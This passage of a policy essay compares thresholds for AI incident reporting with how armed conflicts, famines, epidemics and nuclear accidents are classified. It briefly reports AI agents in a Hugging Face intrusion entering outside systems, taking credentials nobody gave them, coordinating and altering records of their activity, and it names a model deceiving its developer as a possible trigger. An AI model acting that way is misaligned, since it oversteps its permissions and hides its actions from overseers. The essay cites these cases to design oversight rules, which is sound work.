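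Suppose a chatbot provider samples its conversations and estimates how many in every 100,000 encourage self-harm. Over eight weeks it finds 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 13, 8 and 11. The baseline is the average, 10.5. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the weekly figures typically stray from the average, is 1.5. If the law sets the limit at two standard deviations above the baseline, that is 10.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 13.5. A week at 13 needs no report, but a week at 17 does, even if the provider can't identify anyone who was harmed.

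The number of false alarms depends on the limit. If the weekly figures are normally distributed, they will exceed it by chance in about one week in 44, or roughly once a year. A provider tracking twenty kinds of harm would have more than twenty false alarms a year.

Grok's image output would have triggered almost any such rule. It rose from 311,762 images in nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. Outsiders could also measure what the images showed. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that about half the images in a sample from late December showed people in minimal clothing. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share had fallen below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January, after X had added restrictions. But these researchers could see only public posts, and only the company could see images that people made privately in Grok's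 app or on its website.

The rate of harm can also fall while the total grows. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. The estimates rely heavily on extrapolating OpenAI's data to other chatbots, but any trigger based only on a rate could miss an increase like this, so a law would also need a limit on the total.

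The baseline can hide harm. If a provider starts measuring when the problem is already severe, the severe level becomes normal. If it recalculates the baseline every few weeks, a slow rise becomes part of the baseline. Gomez and colleagues would therefore also count sustained increases over a longer period. They would have regulators agree on categories of harm and require continuous measurement before setting any tolerance, because otherwise each developer in effect chooses its own baseline. OpenAI's "signs of psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential", a measure of how far conversations might undermine users' own judgement, already describe overlapping problems in ways that nobody can compare.

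### What public reports can reveal

If providers don't share their data, an authority might try to find patterns in news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested this with self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The researchers applied statistical methods from epidemic surveillance to 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, sorting each month into one of six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They did the same with the mandatory crash reports and compared the results for 2019 to early 2025.

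The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Their phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The pattern in the crash reports changed at five points, and the news-based database picked up two of them. It missed shifts that probably reflect the pandemic and the withdrawal of Cruise, a robotaxi company. It also recorded incidents an average of 170 days late.

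Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes Tesla cars under human supervision and some incidents outside California. Even so, the correlation is so weak that raw news counts are a poor basis for a trigger.

The researchers argue that experts can do better than the statistics. Reading the same news reports with knowledge of the industry, they identified the arrival of Waymo's cars, Cruise's entry in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These events matched two important changes in the crash data. This evidence is limited because the researchers did the reading themselves, years after the events and after analysing the crash data. A fair test would give the news reports to people who had not seen the crash data.

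A second case, on deepfakes, had no mandatory data for comparison. After adjusting for media attention and the spread of the software, the researchers found that the incident rate rose in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed higher for 43 months. But the new level was only 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline, and no month came near the two standard deviations that would have marked an outbreak. A tolerance rule like the one in the chatbot example would never have triggered a report, even though the harm had become lasting.

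Public reports are most useful for showing that a kind of harm exists and for catching cases that companies cannot see. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, note that journalists and intelligence agencies found some state influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. To measure whether a harm is growing, an authority needs compulsory reports of small events and a figure for how much people use the technology, as California has for self-driving cars.

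## How armed conflict is recognised and why recognition comes late

International lawyers often have to judge whether violence has crossed a legal threshold while it is still going on. International humanitarian law, which limits how armies and armed groups may fight and protects people who take no part, applies mainly during an "armed conflict". If violence inside a country falls short of that, nobody can commit a war crime there, however many people die, and human rights law and the country's own criminal law govern what its forces may do. People have to apply the threshold with poor information and often against the wishes of the government concerned. Armed conflict is only an analogy for AI incidents, but international lawyers have decades of experience with a similar problem.

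### Two tests for two kinds of conflict

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties of humanitarian law, do not define armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the conventions, explains in *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) that the omission was deliberate. Earlier law had relied on declarations of war, and the drafters wanted a concept that depended on facts and could adapt to new kinds of fighting.

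The definition lawyers now use comes from a criminal case. Duško Tadić, accused of crimes in the Prijedor region of Bosnia in 1992, argued that there had been no armed conflict there, only a political takeover by the Bosnian Serbs. In October 1995, the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, rejected his argument. They held that any resort to armed force between states creates an armed conflict. Inside a state, the violence must be "protracted" and must set the government against organised armed groups, or set such groups against one another.

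The test for armed conflict between states sets almost no minimum level of violence. A skirmish between border patrols can be enough, and according to a 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, the length of the fighting and the number of dead make no difference. The force must be hostile, so a mistaken shot does not count. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026), in *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing*, call this "first shot" reading dominant, although they question it.

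The threshold for armed conflict is much higher within a state than between states, partly because several delegations at the negotiations wanted to exclude banditry and internal disturbances. A riot that kills a hundred people may not count as an armed conflict, even though one may begin when a foreign patrol wounds a single soldier. California's AI act is similarly odd, since a broken wrist can be reportable when 49 gas victims probably are not. The difference is better justified in the law of war, because a clash between two armies is unlikely to be ordinary crime, whereas much of the violence inside a country is a matter for the police.

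Later judgments turned the test for internal conflicts into two conditions, the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the armed groups, and developed indicators for each. The ICRC lists these indicators of intensity:

- the number, duration and intensity of individual confrontations
- the types of weapons and equipment
- the number and calibre of munitions fired
- the number of fighters and the types of forces involved
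- the number of people killed, wounded, displaced or missing
- the extent of the destruction
- the number of civilians fleeing combat zones
- the involvement of the UN Security Council.

Its indicators of organisation are:

- a command structure and disciplinary rules
- a headquarters
- control of territory
- access to weapons, recruits and training
- a unified military strategy
- the ability to plan and carry out operations
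- the ability to speak with one voice and negotiate agreements such as ceasefires.

Judges weigh the circumstances as a whole, and a group does not have to meet any particular indicator of organisation. Casualties are only one of the eight indicators of intensity. Organisation and intensity must both be established, but when direct evidence of one is missing, evidence of the other can help. For example, if nobody outside an armed group knows how its command works, a series of long battles suggests that someone is giving orders and supplying weapons.

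The battle of La Tablada shows how hard the test can be to apply. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Juan Carlos Abella v. Argentina* (1997), 42 armed people attacked an army barracks in Buenos Aires province on 23 January 1989 and fought Argentine soldiers for about 30 hours. The commission had to decide whether this was an internal disturbance or an armed conflict. Thirty hours is hardly "protracted" in the ordinary sense. The ICRC sets no minimum duration, but it now considers it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be intense enough to meet the test.

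The commission nevertheless decided that the battle was an armed conflict, because the attackers had planned and coordinated a military operation, the armed forces had been directly involved and the violence had been severe. This meant that the army had to treat anyone it captured humanely, but also that its soldiers could lawfully target the attackers while they fought. The decision came more than eight years after the battle, so it could not have guided either side.

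Additional Protocol II of 1977 has a higher threshold than Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, whose basic rules cover every internal conflict. The protocol gives victims more protection, but it applies only in countries that have joined it, and only when government forces are fighting a group that has a responsible command and controls enough territory to sustain military operations and carry out the protocol. The threshold is higher because a group with less control could not meet the protocol's greater demands.

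### Who decides that a conflict exists

International law has no central authority that classifies armed conflicts, so the parties have to work out which law applies to their own operations, much as AI developers have to classify their own incidents.

Governments have reasons not to admit that an armed conflict exists on their territory. Admitting it means accepting that their forces are bound by humanitarian law, and they may fear that it also gives the rebels a kind of recognition. The second fear has no legal basis, since humanitarian law gives armed groups obligations but no special status. Fortin, in *Syria and the geographical scope of international humanitarian law*, quotes a well-known remark by the jurist Richard Baxter that the first defence against humanitarian law is to deny that it applies.

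Early recognition can do harm as well as good. Fortin writes that because humanitarian law permits more lethal force than human rights law does, a government may claim that a conflict exists to defend killings that would otherwise be unlawful. In Syria, she writes, the government labelled protesters as armed groups and pointed to fighting elsewhere to justify a military response.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes its own assessment of whether an armed conflict exists, based where possible on information from its staff in the field. Its view does not bind governments, but according to the ICRC's *Internal conflicts or other situations of violence*, they must consider it in good faith. It normally tells the parties first, in confidence, and the public later. Cahen (2012) explains in *Guest Post from the ICRC's Daniel Cahen Responding to My Post* that the ICRC sometimes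 keeps its conclusion private for fear of losing access to the people it helps.

Courts cannot compel Red Cross staff to testify or use the organisation's reports as evidence. The protection resembles that of NASA's aviation reporting system, where airline staff report mistakes because they trust that they will not be punished. This protection lets the Red Cross see a good deal, but the best-informed observer may therefore be slow to speak publicly.

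Courts can rule authoritatively on whether an armed conflict existed, but they do so years later. The Tadić decision came three years after the events it concerned. The International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* records a judgment of July 2008 on an attack on a Macedonian village in August 2001. A classification made seven years later can support a conviction, but it comes too late for commanders and aid workers who need to know which rules apply at the time.

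### Syria in 2011 and 2012

In Syria, several organisations tried to classify the violence as it grew. Protests for reform began in late February 2011 and spread in March, after the authorities in the southern city of Deraa arrested and mistreated children who had written anti-government graffiti. The army began its first large operation, in Deraa, on 25 April. Army deserters and other opponents of the government formed the Free Syrian Army in August, and according to the ICRC's *The armed conflict in Syria*, parts of the opposition increasingly took up arms in September.

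The UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry on Syria in August 2011. Syria did not allow it to investigate inside the country, so its staff interviewed refugees and deserters abroad, spoke to witnesses by telephone and studied satellite images. In November, the commission said it could verify neither the intensity of the fighting nor the organisation of the armed groups.

By February 2012 the UN commission of inquiry on Syria had conducted 369 interviews. In that month's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry* (2012), the commission was gravely concerned that the violence in some areas might be intense enough to count as armed conflict, but it still could not verify that the Free Syrian Army or other groups were sufficiently organised. The Free Syrian Army's leaders were abroad, and it was unclear how far they controlled the groups that used its name.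 The commission therefore did not apply humanitarian law.

The Red Cross gave its first public classification on 8 May, when its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told Reuters that the fighting in Homs and Idlib met the criteria for an internal armed conflict. It extended the classification to the whole country in mid-July, and its official statement, *Syria* (ICRC, 2012), is dated 17 July. In August, the commission's next *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry* (2012) also found that the violence had met the threshold.

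| Date | Classification | Deaths counted since March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | UN commission cannot verify intensity or organisation | 3,259 by 19 December (government) |
| February 2012 | UN commission cannot verify organisation | 3,838 by 18 January (government); 8,079 by 15 February (a centre linked to opposition committees) |
| May 2012 | Red Cross recognises a conflict in Homs and Idlib | Between the February and July figures |
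| July 2012 | Red Cross recognises a conflict in the whole country | 7,928 by 9 July (government); 17,000 to 22,000 (Syrian non-governmental and opposition groups) |
| August 2012 | UN commission recognises a conflict | Same as July |

These counts show how badly a casualty threshold can work during a crisis. The February figures cover different groups, because the government counted civilians, soldiers and police while the opposition-linked centre counted civilians and army defectors. The UN Human Rights Council's *Situation of human rights in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2013) puts the estimates of Syrian non-governmental and opposition groups at 13,000 to 17,000, although it covers events up to the same day in July as the commission's report. The commission itself could confirm only 840 deaths, all from the five months to 20 July.

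The government's letters to the UN continued to attribute the violence to "terrorist armed groups". Yet Reuters' *Syria now an "internal armed conflict"* (2012) notes that President Bashar al-Assad had said in a speech on 26 June that the country was in a state of war. A leader can evidently talk of war for political purposes while his officials describe the same fighting as a response to terrorism.

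### When the conflict began

The partial classification in May puzzled lawyers, because humanitarian law normally covers a whole country once an internal conflict exists there. The tribunal had held in Tadić that the rules extend to all the territory under a party's control, even where nobody is fighting. Otherwise a prisoner would lose protection when guards moved him to a quieter province. Cahen denied that the Red Cross had invented a new category of local conflict, and said it had named particular cities to remind the government that human rights law still governed its treatment of protesters elsewhere. Fortin finds that this does not fully explain Kellenberger's statement that the criteria were not met in the whole country.

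Grignon (2012), in *Les difficultés entourant la qualification d’une situation de conflit armé non international*, tried to date the start of the conflict in Syria. In her view, the violence was intense enough from late April 2011, but the Free Syrian Army did not exist until August and became sufficiently organised only in the following months. Her evidence of its organisation is mostly indirect. In the autumn the Syrian army had to deploy much larger forces against the rebels, and the rebels became able to mount real offensives. This suggests that they followed orders from a chain of command. She concludes that both conditions, intensity and organisation, had been met since about November 2011, but that nobody could give an exact date at the time.

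Her later article, *The beginning of application of international humanitarian law* (2015), extends the point to conflicts between states and to occupations, where it is also almost impossible to identify a single starting point. The difficulty comes partly from gaps in the evidence, which a court with investigators could reduce, and partly from the definition itself. Organisation and intensity both develop gradually, so two careful lawyers with the same complete evidence could choose dates several weeks apart.

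If Grignon's date is right, the Red Cross took about six months to announce a conflict in two provinces and about eight to announce one in the whole country. She calls its position extremely late and warns against relying on its statements alone, because its operational interests inevitably influence them. Cahen's account supports part of this criticism, since he wrote on 17 July that the organisation had reached its conclusion "a few months ago" and had handled it with some discretion. Some of the delay therefore came after the organisation had decided, and the parties may have known before the public did.

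The UN commission's delay had a different cause. It knew in February that the violence was severe, but it wanted to verify how the armed groups were organised. Grignon was willing to infer this from the way they fought, and in 2024 the ICRC accepted the same kind of inference in principle. She also had the advantage of writing after the conflict had become obvious. The disagreement over the November and August dates was mostly about how much evidence is needed to classify a conflict. Lawmakers face the same question when they choose whether an AI law should require a "reasonable likelihood", a "reasonable belief" or a finished determination.

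### Counting wars by their dead

Researchers who compare wars across countries and decades use a much simpler test. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project whose figures are widely used, records an armed conflict when fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a war if deaths reach 1,000 in that year.

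These thresholds suit research on long-term trends. A researcher who wants to know whether wars have become more common since the 1950s needs a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it, and can wait for the evidence. The rule sometimes gives arbitrary results. If fighting kills 20 people in December and 20 in January and then stops, it reaches the threshold in neither year, but such omissions will hardly affect a trend over seventy years.

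The same result would be much more serious if a number decided whether the wounded were protected or whether an aid agency could demand access. Someone would have to count the dead during the battle, and each side would have a reason to miscount. The thresholds also count only deaths in fighting between organised parties. Unarmed protesters shot by the police are not battle deaths, so a researcher looking at Syria in 2011 would also have had to ask whether there was an organised opponent.

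California's act uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to decide whether officials should receive a first report. Someone has to make that decision early, with incomplete figures. The threshold is easy to state, but it resembles one a researcher would use, and it would suit a historian listing the worst AI incidents of the century.

### What incident definitions could borrow

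Humanitarian law sets a higher threshold for rules that demand more. The basic rules of Article 3, which require little more than humane treatment and care for the wounded, apply in every internal conflict. The more demanding rules of Protocol II apply only when an armed group also controls territory. An AI law could likewise require a few lines about any serious loss of control, and a root cause analysis only for events that pass a higher threshold.

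Indicators are also worth copying, although they have a drawback. A law could define loss of control by factors such as how long agents acted before anyone noticed, and whether they entered systems outside the company, obtained credentials that nobody had given them, coordinated with one another or altered records of their activity. OpenAI's agents took all four of these actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, and no one was hurt. The company could see some of the signs in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion.

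Whether those signs would have been enough in May is debatable. Indicators leave room for disagreement, so a company that does not want to report can always say that the picture is still unclear. In Syria, recognition took months even though the tests for armed conflict already relied on indicators.

A casualty threshold would have been faster in Syria. By the government's own figures, more than 3,000 people had died by December 2011, seven months before the Red Cross recognised a conflict in the whole country. But such a threshold would have treated the shooting of protesters as a war, and so might have given the army wider permission to kill. The assessment was slow because outsiders could not easily see how organised the armed groups were. In AI law, the corresponding conditions are that a model materially contributed to a harm or deceived its developer. A definition that drops the number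 of casualties but keeps such conditions may be nearly as slow to apply.

The ICRC also proposes a rule for aggregating violence, which the state AI laws lack. When several states or armed groups fight as a coalition, the violence involving each one may fall below the intensity threshold. The ICRC would add it together if they coordinate closely, for example through joint operations or shared rules of engagement. A common enemy or ideology is not enough. A similar rule for AI would group the actions of agents that leave one another messages, but not those of the thousands of unconnected people who used Grok to make sexualised images. Those are better grouped by a shared root cause, as in the EU's rules for banks.

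An armed conflict does not end as soon as the violence drops below the level at which it began. The ICRC requires a lasting end to the fighting with no real risk that it will resume, unless one of the parties has ceased to exist. A signed ceasefire is evidence of this but is not enough on its own. A test based on the risk of recurrence might suit AI incidents better than the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which depends on the measures a provider has adopted. OpenAI took measures after the outage of early July, but its agents attacked Hugging Face within days.

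Much of the outside response to Syria did not depend on whether the violence was classified as an armed conflict. The UN commission investigated killings and torture under human rights law while it was still unsure whether humanitarian law applied. The Security Council authorised observers in April 2012, three months before the Red Cross recognised an armed conflict in the whole country. Between mid-2011 and that recognition, the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent brought aid to more than 600,000 people. An AI authority could similarly have the power to ask questions, receive voluntary notices and offer technical help before anyone decides that an event is a critical safety incident.

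This help was limited. Grignon points out that the specific rules on humanitarian assistance exist only if humanitarian law applies. The commission was not allowed to investigate inside Syria at any point in the period. Action below the threshold depended heavily on the consent of the government under investigation, and California's officials likewise depended on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures.

### Where the analogy fails

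Humanitarian law applies as soon as the facts meet the test for armed conflict, whether or not anyone has declared or reported one. If Grignon's date is right, a Syrian soldier who murdered a prisoner in December 2011 could be guilty of a war crime, even though no international body had yet recognised the conflict. The law still applies when recognition comes late, but it protects people less in practice because commanders can claim not to know the rules.

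A duty to report an AI incident can also arise from the facts alone, and a court could later fine a company that failed to notice it had one. The difference from armed conflict is that the value of a report depends almost entirely on when it arrives. If a developer conceals the theft of a model's weights and a court rules seven years later that it should have told the authorities, the ruling may deter other companies, but it comes too late for a warning to be of use.

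Wars are also much more visible than AI incidents. The UN commission could not enter Syria, but it could speak to refugees and examine satellite images, and the Red Cross had staff in the country. An AI developer may hold the only records of what its model did, and outsiders can study them only if the developer agrees. Self-classification is therefore riskier in AI than in war, where other people's evidence can contradict a government's denial.

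The AI problem is easier in one respect, because a confidential incident report does not permit anyone to do harm. Recognising an armed conflict permits more killing, so an observer has good reason to hesitate, and a government may exaggerate the violence as well as deny it. The Red Cross is therefore sensible to be cautious, but its caution is a weak argument for waiting until an AI system has injured someone.

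The threshold for armed conflict exists to regulate violence that is already happening. An earlier classification might have saved some prisoners and civilians in Syria, but it would probably not have prevented the war. An AI incident report is often meant to prevent a second event at another company, which is closer to the purpose of a famine or epidemic alarm.

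## Late and early alarms in famine, epidemics and nuclear accidents

Recognition also came late for the 2011 famine in Somalia and the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In both cases experts had warned months before the formal declaration, and most outside help arrived only after it. In the first hours of the Fukushima nuclear accident, by contrast, Japanese officials ordered people to leave before anyone had rated the accident's severity.

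### Three thresholds for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations share. Analysts classify an area as being in Famine, the highest phase, only if it meets three conditions, which IPC (2025) sets out:

- at least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished
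- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

In a town of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month. According to FEWS NET (2024), the US government's famine warning network, the deaths must result from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. If families starve in an area that misses one of the thresholds, analysts place those households in "Catastrophe" but do not classify the area as in famine.

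People usually run out of food well before they begin to die in large numbers. In the occupied western Netherlands in late 1944, rations fell below subsistence level three months before deaths rose. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey cite this case in *Rethinking current famine classification* (*The Lancet*, 2026) and argue that when a classification depends on mortality, the alarm comes only after avoidable deaths.

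The way researchers measure deaths adds to the delay. In a country without death registers, they visit a sample of households and ask who has died in roughly the past three months. Suppose that five people a day die in a town of 100,000 in the first month, 15 a day in the second and 40 a day in the third. A survey at the end of the third month would give an average of 20 deaths a day, exactly the famine threshold. By then 1,800 people have died, 1,350 more than if the first month's rate had continued, and the death rate is already twice the threshold.

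The length of the survey period can determine whether a death rate is above the famine threshold. In Ayod County, South Sudan, a 2017 survey first found 2.03 deaths per 10,000 people a day, which is above the threshold. *Anatomy of a famine* reports that the final figure was 1.89 because the researchers extended the period from 107 to 126 days.

### Somalia before the declaration

The UN declared famine in two parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. Nur, Busili and colleagues, who worked for the UN's food security unit for Somalia, list the earlier warnings in *2011 famine in South Somalia*. The unit had cautioned in August 2010 that the next rains would probably be poor. After the rains failed, the unit and FEWS NET issued a series of alerts. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records a specific famine warning in March 2011.

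Food shortages and malnutrition in parts of Somalia had passed the famine thresholds by May and June, according to the broadcaster PRI (2013), but analysts could not declare a famine without a death rate. The UN began collecting data on deaths in early July, and its surveys found 2.2 deaths per 10,000 people a day in Bakool, about four in one part of Lower Shabelle and about six in another.

Elsewhere the death-rate condition delayed the classification for longer. FEWS NET's *Famine in Somalia* (2012) reports that in July malnutrition exceeded its threshold in 11 of 16 survey locations, while death rates exceeded theirs in only five areas. In the Bay region, up to 55 percent of children were acutely malnourished, nearly twice the required share. Malnutrition there was no lower in July than in August, but the July death rate among farming and herding families was 1.10, below the threshold.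 It reached 2.17 in August, and the UN declared famine there on 5 September.

*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013), the main study of the death toll, estimates that there were 258,000 excess deaths, or deaths beyond those expected without the emergency, between October 2010 and April 2012. About half were children under five. The excess deaths began in October 2010, nine months before the declaration of famine, and exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011.

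The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia* says 120,000 people died before the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011, but does not explain the calculation. The figure is plausible. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) reports about 30,000 excess deaths a month from May to August 2011, or some 80,000 between 1 May and 20 July. That leaves 40,000 for the previous seven months, or fewer than 6,000 a month. If this is right, nearly half the victims died before the declaration.

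The estimate for the early months is the weakest part of this evidence. Surveys covered little of the period before May 2011, so Checchi and Robinson used a statistical model based on wages, food prices, fighting, epidemics and the presence of aid. They expected its death rates to be off by no more than 0.5 per 10,000 people a day about 77 percent of the time. The normal rate was 0.5 to 0.8, so the estimate of a small rise in late 2010 could easily be wrong. With two other ways of calculating the normal rate, the rise starts in December, and the total ranges from 143,000 to 273,000 across all three methods. But all three show deaths rising well before the declaration.

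### Whether an earlier declaration would have helped

An earlier declaration might have brought aid sooner. Seal and Bailey (2013) write in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that agencies did not scale up their work until famine was declared, which was by definition too late. Checchi and Robinson also found that aid arrived mostly after mortality and other indicators had reached the levels of the scale's highest phase, although every phase is supposed to prompt action.

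But Seal and Bailey call the warnings "sufficient, timely, and robust". The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned several aid agencies. The World Food Programme, the UN's main provider of food aid, had withdrawn from the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were diverting food. Aid workers feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism laws, and funding for the area fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Agencies did not ask for more money because they thought donors would refuse.

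The declaration did not remove these obstacles, but it seems to have made inaction harder to defend. An earlier declaration might have saved many people, though not all of those who died before 20 July, since much of the south would still have been hard to reach. Seal and Bailey would prefer funding to be released automatically when agreed early-warning indicators reach a set level, so that donors could not delay it until they were sure of a famine.

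### How the famine scale changed

The IPC has since made it easier to act on incomplete evidence. If an area clearly exceeds two of the three thresholds and analysts can reasonably infer that it exceeds the third, they may classify a famine on "reasonable evidence". Version 3.0 of the IPC's technical manual also introduced the label "Famine Likely" for places where the available data are insufficient but suggest a famine.

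These changes bring the famine scale closer to the "reasonable belief" standard in New York's AI law, because analysts no longer have to prove every element before reporting a famine. They have not ended the delays. De Zwarte and colleagues write that about 95 percent of Gaza's population was in the third phase or worse from December 2023, but that the IPC's Famine Review Committee, which checks possible famines, did not classify one in Gaza Governorate until 22 August 2025 because it lacked robust mortality data. The usual death rate in Gaza had been below 0.1 per 10,000 people a day, so deaths had to increase more than twentyfold to reach the famine threshold, compared with six- or sevenfold in rural Somalia.

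They also warn that strict thresholds encourage authorities to restrict access to data, because analysts cannot confirm a famine without it. AI developers have a similar incentive under laws whose thresholds depend on data that only the developer holds.

In October 2026, the IPC took the lower step of issuing an alert for parts of Sudan. UN News' *Sudan* reports that malnutrition was rising and had reached 38 percent among children in one camp for displaced people and 30.8 percent in another. The Famine Review Committee published the alert even though it did not have enough survey data for a full analysis. Donors had supplied less than half the money requested in that year's humanitarian appeal.

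### The WHO's emergency declaration and Ebola

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. The declaration is for an extraordinary event that threatens to spread disease across borders and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides with advice from a committee of outside experts.

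The WHO's test for an international health emergency has no minimum number of cases or deaths, so it cannot delay a declaration in the way the famine threshold did. But a declaration based on judgement can also be late, as it was in the West African Ebola epidemic. The first known victim, a small boy in a Guinean village, probably died in December 2013. Laboratories identified the virus in March 2014, and on 23 March the WHO announced that Guinea had reported 49 cases and 29 deaths. By the end of that month the virus had reached Liberia. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control. The WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths had been reported. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

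The three months before Guinea's notice were mostly detection delay, in a poor forest region where few doctors had ever seen Ebola. The four and a half months after it were largely classification delay, because the WHO already knew about the outbreak. One reason for this delay was that new cases in Guinea fell for a time in the spring, so the epidemic looked as if it might be ending. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show another reason, which is that senior officials discussed a declaration in June but feared it would anger the affected governments and harm their economies.

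An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in July 2015 that the WHO's delay in declaring the Ebola outbreak an emergency was significant and unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate level of alert, because the WHO could choose only between a full emergency and none. A committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations in 2016 also wanted an intermediate alert, but it mainly blamed governments and the WHO for failing to carry out existing rules.

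### Notice within 24 hours

One of those rules covers the step before a declaration. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that *may* constitute an international emergency. Its officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

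Two yes answers are enough to require a country to notify the WHO. If eight nurses at a hospital near an international airport develop a pneumonia that no test can identify, the event is unusual and the disease may well spread abroad, so the health ministry would have to notify the WHO even if all eight recovered.

For four diseases, officials must report even a single case and can skip the four questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Gomez and colleagues stress that this duty does not depend on the current number of cases. Ebola is on a separate list of diseases for which officials must always go through the four questions.

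The 24 hours start only after the assessment, so this is partly a decision clock, and governments may be tempted to decide slowly. To limit such delays, the regulations expect national authorities to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. The WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as news reports or doctors, and ask the government to verify it, so it can look into an outbreak that the government has not reported.

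Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for an international emergency over an infectious disease that, among other things, is spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. The WHO can therefore declare one before hospitals are full. The amendments kept the 24-hour duty to notify. Several governments had proposed an intermediate alert like the one the Ebola reviews recommended, but the final text left it out.

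The new level helps with a disease that is already an international emergency, but the problem in 2014 was that the WHO had not declared one. In a similar outbreak today, the Director-General would still have to choose whether or not to declare an emergency, although the WHO can issue warnings and send staff either way.

### Rating a nuclear accident

Nuclear regulators explain the severity of accidents to the public with the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. The lowest three of its seven levels cover incidents and the upper four cover accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

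The scale also covers events that release no radiation. Besides harm to people and the environment, regulators consider damage to the barriers around radioactive material and the loss of safety systems. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain disabled several safety systems without releasing any radioactivity, and regulators gave it level 3. Such near misses can't be rated higher than 3, so they are recorded on the scale but never count as accidents. California's AI act has no comparable category for an attack that nearly killed two hundred people but hurt nobody.

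On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut almost all power to the six-reactor plant at Fukushima, and three of the reactors melted down. The dates of the notices and protective measures are given below separately from the dates of the ratings.

| Date in 2011 | Notices and measures | INES rating |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 15:42 | The operator, TEPCO, tells the government that the plant has lost its alternating-current power | None |
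| 11 March, 16:45 | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm emergency cooling | None |
| 11 March, 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency | None |
| 11 March, 21:23 | The government orders people within 3 km to leave | None |
| 12 March | The government extends the evacuation to 10 km and then 20 km | Level 3, then 4 |
| 18 March | The evacuation zone remains in place | Level 5 |
| 12 April | The government is preparing to evacuate further areas | Level 7 |

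Regulators took a month to give the Fukushima accident the highest rating, level 7, mainly because that rating depends on how much radioactive material has escaped. It requires a release equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. When Japan's nuclear regulator raised the rating on 12 April, it estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, most of which had escaped in March. Outside experts had rated the accident higher than Japan did before then, and the head of France's nuclear safety authority called it a level 6 accident on 15 March.

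The delay in rating the accident did not hold up the evacuation, because Japanese law required TEPCO to report specified conditions at the plant, including a loss of power, before anyone knew whether radiation would escape. Japan passed that law after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999. The IAEA also passed on information from Japan on 11 March, before the first rating.

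International notice does not depend on the scale either. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to immediately notify the states that an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, if a release has happened or is likely and could cross a border with significant effects. The duty can therefore apply before any release happens.

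The government received early notice, but many residents did not hear in time. A commission of Japan's parliament found that only about 20 percent of residents of the plant's host town knew of the accident when the order to leave the 3 km zone came. The evacuation also did harm, because dozens of frail patients from hospitals and care homes died during or soon after it. Most of those deaths reflect poor preparation, but they are a reason to distinguish early notice, which does little harm, from early evacuation.

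### A finding to test on AI incidents

These cases suggest that a late formal classification does less damage when a separate, lower threshold triggers the first notice. At Fukushima, TEPCO did not have to predict the severity of the accident to report a loss of power, and the government did not need a rating to evacuate people.

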